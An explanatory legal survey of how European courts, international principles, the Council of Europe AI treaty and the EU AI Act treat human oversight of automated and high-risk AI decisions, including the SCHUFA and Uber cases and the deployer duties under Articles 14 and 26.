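In the other appeals, the court also treated the allocation of rides, the calculation of prices and Ola's "fraud probability score" as automated decisions. The companies had to disclose the factors they considered and, at an aggregate level, the relative weight of those factors. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records an October 2023 ruling that Uber had failed to comply, with a penalty of €584,000.

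### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The person who uses an algorithm's output may work for a different company from the one that runs it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. After the data protection authority rejected her complaint, a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

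On 7 December 2023 the Court answered that it is, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that a "decision" under Article 22 is a broad concept that can include the result of a calculation, and that the scoring was fully automated profiling. The score also affected the woman significantly, since according to the Wiesbaden court, lenders refused loans in almost all cases where it was too low.

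The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could avoid Article 22 because it had not made the refusal. The lender, meanwhile, could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The court did not say how often a lender must follow the score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Suppose one bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another interviews them and accepts a third. The score would very probably count as a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second, although the agency did the same thing for both. An agency therefore can't know its own legal position without knowing how its customers use its scores.

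In *SCHUFA*, the court looked at what happens in practice, and a loan officer with full authority to ignore the score may never do so. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the same problem in institutions whose rules assume that a human decides when a machine in fact directs the decision. The judgment covers some of these cases because the court examined the machine's influence. Later law, including the AI Act, raises separate questions about who must supervise such a score.

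The Wiesbaden court also had to examine whether Germany's national provision on credit scoring could authorise the practice under the GDPR's opening clause. The Court of Justice expressed serious doubts that the provision was compatible with EU law. A member state cannot use the clause to approve automated decisions without meeting the GDPR's conditions.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, read both *SCHUFA* and *Ligue des droits humains* as linking human intervention with fairness. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the passenger case, a person has to correct the machine's errors, while in *SCHUFA* the credit agency keeps its duties even if a person makes a later decision.

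### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

A person needs some idea of the reasons for an automated decision to contest it or ask a human to reconsider it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency cited trade secrecy and would not adequately explain the assessment.

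In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The agency could, for example, tell her how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. If the agency considered some information secret, it had to give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests. Austria could not have a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

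The Court derived this right from Article 15 of the GDPR, but explained that its purpose is to help people use their Article 22 rights to express their view and contest a decision. The explanation is for the person affected, and the Court did not specify what information the human reviewer needs, although a reviewer who understands less than the applicant could hardly assess the applicant's objections. The Court also did not resolve Metikoš's objection, because the case concerned a decision that fell within Article 22.

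### Uber's open cases in 2026

The dispute about Uber's deactivations has also reached regulators. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reported on 24 August that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €824.99 million, in a case that began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The authority found no human intervention at all when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently deactivated them for low ratings.

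This allegation is simpler than the one in the 2023 judgment, which concerned employees whose influence Uber could not prove. But Uber denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations and said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*, a news report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reported that the company would appeal. A court may therefore have to decide whether a short suspension affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

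A Dutch collective action raises a similar question about much smaller decisions. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically choosing which driver is offered each ride and setting the pay for it. The foundation is suing for drivers in seven countries, including the United Kingdom. A decision about one ride rarely affects a driver much, but together these decisions determine the driver's income. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's 2023 treatment of pricing and ride allocation supports the claim.

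### How the tests compare

A reviewer can depart from a machine's output only if they have the power to do so and enough information to see when the output is wrong. Outsiders also need a record to tell whether the review took place. Courts have weighed these three elements differently.

| Ruling | Main legal source | Power to depart from the output | Information | Record or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
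| Opinion 1/15 (2017) | EU Charter | A person re-examines each positive result before any harmful measure | Not specified | Not specified |
| French Constitutional Council (2018) | French constitution | On appeal, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone | The authority must understand the algorithm well enough to explain it | The decision must mention the algorithm |
| Italian Council of State, no. 8472 (2019) | GDPR and Italian administrative law | A human can control, validate or refute the result | Full knowledge of the algorithm and its criteria | The authority must show that the algorithm works lawfully |
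| *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | PNR Directive and EU Charter | Reviewers must stop unfounded matches | Objective criteria and an understandable reason for the match | Reviewers document their work |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2023) | GDPR and regulators' guidelines | Staff must do more than a symbolic act | Not specified | The company must show what staff did |
| *SCHUFA* (2023) | GDPR | Depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score | Not specified | Evidence of the lender's practice |

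Neither these courts nor the regulators' guidelines set a minimum time per case or a required rate at which reviewers must disagree with the system. Even a high rate is hard to interpret. Reviewers of passenger data rejected most matches, which suggests that they checked them properly but also that the system worked poorly. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is difficult to prove, partly because for many decisions nobody can establish what the correct, unbiased outcome would have been.

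These rulings would apply differently to the same case. Suppose a caseworker at a public housing office confirms 300 refusals a week based on scores from an outside company. She may overrule any of them, but she sees only the score, and the system records only her click. Her formal power to overrule would not be enough for the Amsterdam court, which would want evidence of what she examined. Under *SCHUFA*, the company's score could itself be the decision if the office almost always follows it. The Italian court would ask how she could refute a result that she cannot understand. Under the French ruling, however, her click could help the office, because the limit on self-revising algorithms does not apply if the click means that the algorithm is no longer the sole basis for the refusals.

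## International principles and the Council of Europe treaty, 2019 to 2026

While courts were deciding what a human reviewer has to do, expert groups and international organisations wrote principles for AI as a whole. The principles applied even to systems that use no personal data, such as software that balances a power grid, but nobody could enforce them. The Council of Europe then negotiated a binding treaty on AI. Its first draft gave people a right to human review, but the final text does not contain the words "human oversight".

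### Three sets of principles

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from industry, universities and civil society to write ethical guidance. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 list seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight. An organisation can keep a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. The experts thought that intervention in every decision was often impossible or undesirable, so they proposed that the less a person can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. For example, a bank whose fraud filter blocks payments within milliseconds could test the filter more thoroughly because no employee can step in.

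The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles a month later. In them, the OECD asked "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life, to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". It did not define this phrase, and "such as" let an organisation choose a different safeguard. In the 2024 revision, the OECD replaced the phrase with "human agency and oversight" and extended the safeguards to misuse and unintended uses. It added that there should be ways, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

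UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, mainly addressed states. Under its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* of November 2021, states should ensure that a person or an existing legal entity is always responsible for each stage of an AI system's life. UNESCO's concept of human oversight includes both supervision by individuals and public oversight. People may hand control to a machine in limited contexts, but they keep ultimate responsibility.

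Under the recommendation, people should "as a rule" not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. This wording allows exceptions. A defibrillator that used AI to decide whether to give a shock might need one, because the patient could die while the device waited for a doctor's approval. Under a second passage, a human should make the final determination if a decision may involve life and death, or if its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. That includes decisions that put no one's life at risk, such as demolishing a house.

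| Text | Who should act | What they oversee | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Those who develop, deploy or use AI | Single decisions, the running system or its overall use | Anything from intervening in one decision to not using the system |
| OECD Principles (2019) | AI actors | Not specified | "Human determination", which the OECD left undefined |
| OECD Principles (2024 revision) | AI actors | The system, including misuse and unintended uses | Overriding, repairing or decommissioning it, as appropriate |
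| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Mainly states | Every stage of a system's life | The final decision in the gravest cases |

None of these texts explains how a reviewer should examine a case, which was the question before the courts.

### From a checklist to the AI Act

The 2019 guidelines end with a list of questions for people who build or use AI, including whether they have ensured a "stop button or procedure" for safely aborting an operation, and whether it aborts the process entirely or in part, or hands control to a human. In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, the Commission used the same phrase to illustrate one form of oversight, such as a human being able to stop a driverless car when driving becomes unsafe. Article 14 of the AI Act contains a slightly changed version of the phrase. Providers of high-risk systems must, as appropriate and proportionate, enable the overseer to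 interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

The law turned the experts' question into a duty for a particular company, and an authority can enforce it with fines. The duty is also more precise because it requires the system to stop in a safe state, which a robot arm does not do if it freezes while holding a heavy load over a worker. However, the duty covers only high-risk systems, while the experts had asked about self-learning and autonomous systems generally. Its wording also omits the option of handing control to a human.

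The stated purpose of oversight also changed. In the experts' guidelines and the White Paper, oversight was meant to keep AI from undermining human autonomy, whereas under Article 14 it is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's preamble still mentions personal autonomy where it summarises the guidelines.

### Whether principles postpone regulation

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the EU expert group, criticised the guidelines as soon as they appeared. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that he had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The final guidelines called these only critical concerns. In his view, industry encourages ethical debates to delay or prevent effective laws.

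Lawmakers did use the principles. The Commission published its White Paper ten months after the guidelines and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act prohibits some forms of social scoring. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty lists the OECD and UNESCO texts among those the drafters took into account. The drafters also adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. The AI Act's definition has the same origin, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), so the two laws define what they regulate in largely the same way.

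This shows that principles can prepare regulation, but not that they speed it up. The first provisions of the AI Act began to apply in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines, and nobody can know whether legislators would have acted faster without them.

### How the right to human review left the treaty

The AI Convention is a framework convention: it sets broad principles and gives states considerable discretion in applying them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the advantages that a preparatory committee saw in this form: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, make states more willing to commit, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

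The same committee nevertheless wanted a firm rule on human review. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, traced what became of it:

- **December 2021.** The committee recommended, as a minimum for the public sector, a mandatory right to human review of decisions that an AI system takes or informs.
- **June 2022.** The first draft contained such a right for decisions affecting people's rights and interests. Where appropriate, people would also have the option of dealing with a human.
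- **July 2023.** The right to human review was gone, but the option of dealing with a human remained.
- **December 2023.** That option was gone too. Draft Article 15 still recognised the importance of human review or oversight, in brackets to show that states had not agreed on it.
- **May 2024.** The Council of Europe adopted the treaty without either right and without the bracketed words.

The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft also included an option for the preamble that referred to "human agency and oversight", the heading from the EU guidelines. The negotiators did not choose that option.

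The drafting group met in private, so the official record does not show who objected. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding wording on human involvement. Critics regarded the weaker text as a concession to win signatures from countries outside Europe. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had asked for an explicit right to human review, and its Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for a reference to human review to be restored to Article 15. Jasper Finke, an expert who helped shape the treaty, attributed its abstract principles to a lack of time, according to the news site Digital Watch. A lack of time may explain why the text has few details, but not why negotiators removed a right that was in the first draft.

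### What the treaty requires

Article 8 of the treaty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that fit the context and the risks. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe interprets oversight broadly to include audits, certification, technical standards, supervisory authorities and public education. It only encourages states to ensure effective human oversight. A state could therefore argue that it complies with Article 8 if an authority audits its benefits software once a year, even if no official reviews any of the software's decisions.

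Article 14 concerns remedies for human rights violations. States must ensure that relevant information about systems that may significantly affect human rights is documented and provided to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, to the people affected. People must receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by the system and be able to complain to an authority.

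Article 14 of the treaty covers decisions "substantially informed" by AI, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to solely automated decisions. Suppose a caseworker at a public housing office seriously considers a software recommendation and then refuses an application. Article 22 would not apply because of the caseworker's involvement, and on the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's reading, the applicant would also lose the GDPR right to an explanation of the software's logic. Article 14 could still entitle the applicant to enough information to contest the refusal. But each state decides what "substantially informed" means, and it must provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations require them.

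Under Article 15, people must have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" if an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. The article does not list the guarantees. According to the explanatory report, they should include, "for instance", human oversight, such as review by a person before or after the decision. Overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. This passage is almost identical to one in the AI Act's preamble, so the EU's wording appears in the commentary on the treaty but not in the treaty.

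Amoroso concludes that the explanatory report on the AI Convention can help to clarify Article 15 but cannot make human oversight compulsory. Amoroso explains that, under the general rules of treaty interpretation, an explanatory report can sometimes be part of the context in which a treaty must be read. The report on Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty, expressly has that status. The report on the AI Convention instead includes a disclaimer that it is not an authoritative interpretation, and its passage on human oversight uses the word "should".

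Article 16 requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each state must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with human rights.

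Amoroso nevertheless argues that human rights law in general obliges states to require human oversight wherever AI substantially influences decisions that may harm people's rights. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to have rules that minimise foreseeable risks to human rights. AI systems make errors that even their developers cannot predict, and people can catch many of these because humans make different kinds of mistakes. On this argument, the duty lasts as long as no technical safeguard can replace human judgement.

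This argument is about how the law should develop, since the duty to minimise risks has traditionally concerned dangers such as hazardous industry and pollution. It also depends on the claims that human overseers catch errors and that software cannot check other software equally well. The first claim needs experimental evidence, and the second may become harder to defend as AI improves. Amoroso himself warns that oversight can become rubber-stamping if staff lack time or fear punishment for mistakes.

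### Companies, national security and defence

The treaty's principles and obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that sorts asylum applications for a ministry. For all other companies, each state must declare whether it intends to apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. According to the explanatory report, such measures need not involve new legislation and may be voluntary. So a state could encourage banks to adopt a code of conduct on reviewing credit refusals, while its tax office would have to meet the treaty's obligations. Stoyanova counts this indirect treatment of private companies among the ways negotiators lowered the treaty's protection.

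The declarations made so far differ on how the treaty will cover private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The remaining signatories can make theirs when they ratify.

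States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a private company carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers multipurpose systems to the extent that they are used for anything other than national security. If an intelligence agency and a city's traffic police used the same face recognition software, the treaty would normally apply only to the police's use. The treaty does not cover national defence.

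The AI Act similarly excludes systems used exclusively for national security, so neither law requires human oversight of them. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but they do not specify who must supervise an AI system.

### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It has one, from the EU, which ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*.

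Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) reported. The others include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Japan. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification, and there is no sign of another ratification since. The treaty takes effect only after a fifth ratification and a waiting period of at least three months, so it was not in force at the beginning of December 2026 and cannot take effect before April 2027. Some websites wrongly state that it took effect in 2025.

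The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 member states do belong, but they are not expected to ratify. The three must therefore come from other European countries, 15 of which have signed. Until a country ratifies, signing only commits it to avoiding acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

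### How the treaty and EU law fit together

In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union, made up of member states' ministers, explained why only the EU should become a party to the treaty. The treaty overlaps so much with the AI Act and other EU laws that it might affect them, which gives the EU exclusive power to conclude it. The EU is to implement the treaty only through those laws, so national parliaments, such as Germany's and Spain's, do not need to pass separate statutes.

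Article 27 of the treaty allows EU member states to continue applying EU law in their relations with each other. If a Belgian authority uses a French company's software to screen benefit claims, the AI Act and the GDPR determine what each must do. Other countries can rely on the same clause to the extent that the EU's internal market rules bind them. The treaty applies in full between the EU and any other party, such as the United Kingdom if it ratifies.

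The number of votes the EU will have under the treaty is in dispute. Countries that join will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the treaty, and the EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join the treaty as well. The Council also told the Commission not to discuss or take positions on national security at the conference, because national security remains the member states' responsibility.

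Inside the EU, the treaty adds few duties to those companies and authorities already have. Its main effect would come from ranking above the AI Act. Once in force, it will bind the EU's institutions and member states, and courts will have to interpret the Act consistently with it as far as possible. If the EU later weakened the Act, someone could argue that the weaker version breached the treaty, but that argument would be difficult to win because Articles 8 and 15 of the treaty are worded so generally.

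The treaty could make more difference outside the EU. The AI Act applies to systems that companies sell or use in the EU, whereas any country may eventually be able to join the treaty. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, stresses this openness to non-European states in *The World's First Binding Treaty on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*. A country that joined without a law on automated decisions would have to give people enough information to contest them, at least where its authorities use AI in ways that significantly affect human rights.

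### Too vague to matter, or a floor

A government could use the treaty's wording to justify changing nothing. States must "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough. According to the explanatory report, the treaty creates no new human rights, and states decide when an AI system's effect on human rights is significant. Enforcement is also weak. States must report on their measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, but they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the conference's recommendations do not bind them. The negotiators also deliberately removed human oversight from the text, which a state that requires none can cite in its defence.

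Those who see the treaty as a minimum standard rely on Articles 21 and 22, under which the treaty may not reduce existing rights or prevent a state from giving people stronger protection. The EU can therefore keep its stricter rules while other countries accept a common minimum. Stoyanova argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker, because states must apply them consistently with human rights law, which continues to develop. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights. It could use the AI Convention's principles in a case about a welfare algorithm, for example, and its judgment would bind the state concerned.

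The second view is more convincing for information and complaints than for human oversight. Article 14 lists things a person can request, and a court or ombudsman can check whether an authority provided them. For oversight, the treaty sets a minimum only if judges or the conference interpret Article 15 as requiring one, and the conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force.

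## The human oversight duties in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

While negotiators were removing human oversight from the AI Convention, the EU was making it compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversee them. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, counts 12 requirements in Article 14. The article does not apply yet. Following a 2026 amendment, it will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Its wording is unchanged from 2024 in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026.

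In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission took the view that a high-risk system under the AI Act stays high-risk even if a person is involved, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a human reviewer does not change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a decision falls outside Article 22 if an employee genuinely examines the case.

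### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. A program that shows a radiologist only the word "benign" could fail this requirement, however skilled the radiologist is, because it gives them nothing to check.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where these risks persist even though the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The Act leaves open whether a provider that exceeds those other requirements may offer weaker oversight in return. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*,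 see little room for this, because all the requirements apply together and every system concerned is high-risk.

Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, software that flags suspicious benefit claims could display the reasons for each flag, and the provider could specify that a second official at the welfare office should re-examine a sample. According to Recital 73, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, systems should also, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override.

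Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of available tools;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
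- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These abilities cover only part of what an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer has the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The list in paragraph 4 deals well with power and knowledge. On self-control it mentions only awareness of automation bias, and an overseer can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a person's mind wanders. Paragraph 4 does not mention boredom or workload. It also does not address intentions, although a recruiter who wants to finish the day's applications by five o'clock has a reason to accept whatever the software suggests.

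The first four paragraphs of Article 14 do not require a person to approve an output before it takes effect. The Commission's 2020 White Paper had mentioned such approval as one possible form of oversight, as Griesel and Matschak note, but the legislature did not make it a general rule. Baum and Laux think a person who monitors a system well under Article 14 may protect people better than one who approves each decision without scrutiny, so they do not see the lack of such a rule as a weakness.

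Only paragraph 5 always puts people in the loop. If a stadium may lawfully use cameras to recognise banned fans, its staff cannot turn anyone away because the system identified them until two competent people have separately confirmed the identification. EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Ho-Dac and Martinez criticise this exemption, which covers situations where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 still prohibits police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects solely because a system found a match in recorded footage, but an examination by one officer, rather than two, may be enough to meet that requirement.

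### What changed between the proposal and the Act

Some changes to the 2021 proposal made the duties easier to meet, while others tightened or clarified them.

| Point | Commission proposal (2021) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Overseers "fully" understand the system's capacities and limitations | They "properly" understand the relevant ones |
| Who oversees | "Individuals", with an ambiguous German version | Natural persons |
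| Choice of measures | No express test of proportionality | Measures match the risks, autonomy and context |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | The system must also halt in a safe state |
| Competence of overseers | Only in the preamble | A binding duty of the deployer |
| Two-person check | No exception | Exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum |

The first change was hard to avoid. Griesel and Matschak explain that complete understanding of partly autonomous systems is barely achievable. A strict reading of "fully" could therefore have kept many of these systems off the market. The words "properly" and "relevant" set an achievable standard, but they also let the provider decide which limitations matter.

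The safe-state requirement covers cases in which stopping a system is dangerous. For example, switching off a program that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could kill the patient. Parliament had wanted to go further and exclude interventions that would increase the risks or worsen the system's performance. The negotiators dropped this clause, and Griesel and Matschak do not understand why. One possible objection to the clause is that a provider could have used it to restrict the stop function whenever its system performed better than people on average, even though overseers are there for the cases where it does not.

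### What deployers have to do

In the European Commission's official text of the Act, *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a nurse who oversees software that predicts sepsis should know what its score means and be allowed to disregard it. The Act does not define "support", which could reasonably include enough time and a colleague to ask.

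Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

Article 26 does not expressly require the oversight to be effective. Article 14 requires a system that people *can* effectively oversee, which is a requirement about the product. Parliament had proposed that deployers implement oversight in accordance with Article 14 and give overseers the resources to supervise effectively, but the negotiators dropped this proposal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the requirement of competent overseers as the only explicit oversight obligation. A court could still infer a duty of effective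 oversight from the word "necessary", since training that leaves someone unable to spot errors falls short of the necessary training.

The Act also does not specify how many overseers a deployer needs or, as Griesel and Matschak note, whether it may hire an outside firm for the job. Inspectors can check documentation or accuracy against fixed thresholds, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective oversight as difficult to assess with traditional tests. The legal scholar Melanie Fink suggests looking at the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). She also warns against assuming that adding a person automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

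### How a duty passes from provider to deployer

If a software company sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

The duty begins with risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, such as recruiters interviewing only the ten highest-ranked applicants. The provider must first reduce this risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add control measures for what design cannot eliminate. It must also give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable. This order limits the choice in Article 14, because a provider cannot leave everything to the deployer if a design change would work.

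The company makes the program show reasons for each ranking. It also decides that a second recruiter should reread 50 low-ranked applications every week without seeing their ranks, which only the chain can arrange. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures and the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. The chain must then carry out the weekly check, because Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, but it can choose who does the check and on which day.

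If the company never thinks of the weekly check, the chain has no instruction to follow, and Article 26 does not require it to devise its own check. The company may have breached Article 14, but someone has to notice the breach. The instructions might also recommend only "appropriate human review", which the chain could interpret as a glance at the list. Griesel and Matschak conclude that the deployer always depends on the provider's preparatory work.

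A measure can also be unrealistic. The company may have designed the weekly check for trained personnel specialists, while the chain leaves hiring to store managers. Article 9 only requires the provider to give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer. Griesel and Matschak think a reasonable guess would satisfy this, without any investigation, and argue that providers should have to adapt the measures to the deployer's expected competence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a more practical test, in which providers ask whether the measures they leave to the deployer are appropriate and feasible, whether the instructions explain how to carry them out, and whether both sides keep exchanging feedback as new risks emerge.

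Even with good instructions, a manager with 4,000 applications and two free hours may tick off the weekly check without reading anything. The chain would probably have breached its duty to provide the necessary support, but the Act sets no workload limit to measure this against. The manager may still take the blame for a discriminatory ranking. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites Fink's warning that an overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge", someone held responsible for failures they could not realistically prevent.

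Data Protection Report explains that the chain becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on the program or builds an AI agent for sifting CVs. It then has to meet Article 14 itself, possibly without knowing much about how the underlying software works.

A fundamental rights impact assessment can expose some of these failures before anyone uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry one out before first using most of the systems listed in Annex III. The same duty applies to deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe, among other things, how they will implement the oversight measures in the instructions, and send the results to the authority. A public hospital that bought the ranking program would have to write down who does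 the weekly check, but the supermarket chain would not. Because the description follows the instructions, even the hospital could overlook a measure that the provider had left out of them.

Member states may have more freedom to add to the fundamental rights impact assessment than to the requirements for the product itself. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum which national authorities can exceed, whereas the provider's duties are fully harmonised. On this view, a state could require its hospitals to test whether their overseers catch errors, but could not make the software company add a second confirmation screen.

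### Grading the duties

Ho-Dac and Martinez found that understanding, monitoring and intervention are scattered across the Act. Understanding appears in the abilities that Article 14 lists and in the competence that Article 26 requires. Monitoring depends on being able to interpret the output, which in turn depends on the information that Article 13 requires. Intervention includes overriding an output and stopping the system.

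Their grading by verb makes a duty strong (*must*), medium (*should*) or weak (*may*). They call a rule strict if people can apply it as written, and variable if it leaves them to judge what it requires. Four provisions illustrate the method:

| Provision | Strength | Application | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(2): assign competent, trained people with authority and support | High | Strict | The deployer must do this whatever the system |
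| Article 14(3): choose measures that match risks, autonomy and context | High | Variable | The provider must act, but judges what is proportionate |
| Article 14(4): the overseer's five abilities | Medium | Mixed | The overseer must be able to act, but need not do so |
| Article 26(3): organise one's own resources | Low | Variable | The deployer may choose how to carry out the measures |

Ho-Dac and Martinez found that the Act's duties are mostly strong but also mostly variable, which could weaken oversight. In the hiring example, the company must provide oversight measures but largely decides how demanding they are.

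The grade can depend on whether the duty falls on the deployer or the provider. For the deployer, Ho-Dac and Martinez rate Article 14(4) as medium, because a recruiter who can override the ranking does not have to. But they also infer strict duties for the provider from the same paragraph, such as including a stop button. This inference seems too strong, since the provider only has to enable each ability "as appropriate and proportionate". A company could plausibly argue that a ranking program needs no stop button because a recruiter can ignore the list.

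Ho-Dac and Martinez's distinction between strict and variable duties is also not entirely firm. They classify the duty to design for effective oversight in Article 14(1) as strict, but applying the word "effectively" requires judgement, as does deciding what training is "necessary". The two-person check comes closest to a strict rule because an inspector can verify how many people took part, but someone still has to decide whether both were competent. Ho-Dac and Martinez expect technical standards to supply some of the missing detail, for instance on overseers' qualifications.

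### No definition, and no right for the people affected

Ho-Dac and Martinez argue that a legal definition of human oversight would exclude practices that merely resemble it, such as switching a system off for reasons unrelated to any serious risk, and would give standards writers something to build on. They acknowledge the main counterargument, that the Act covers so many different uses that detailed duties could overburden the whole AI industry without fitting any one sector well.

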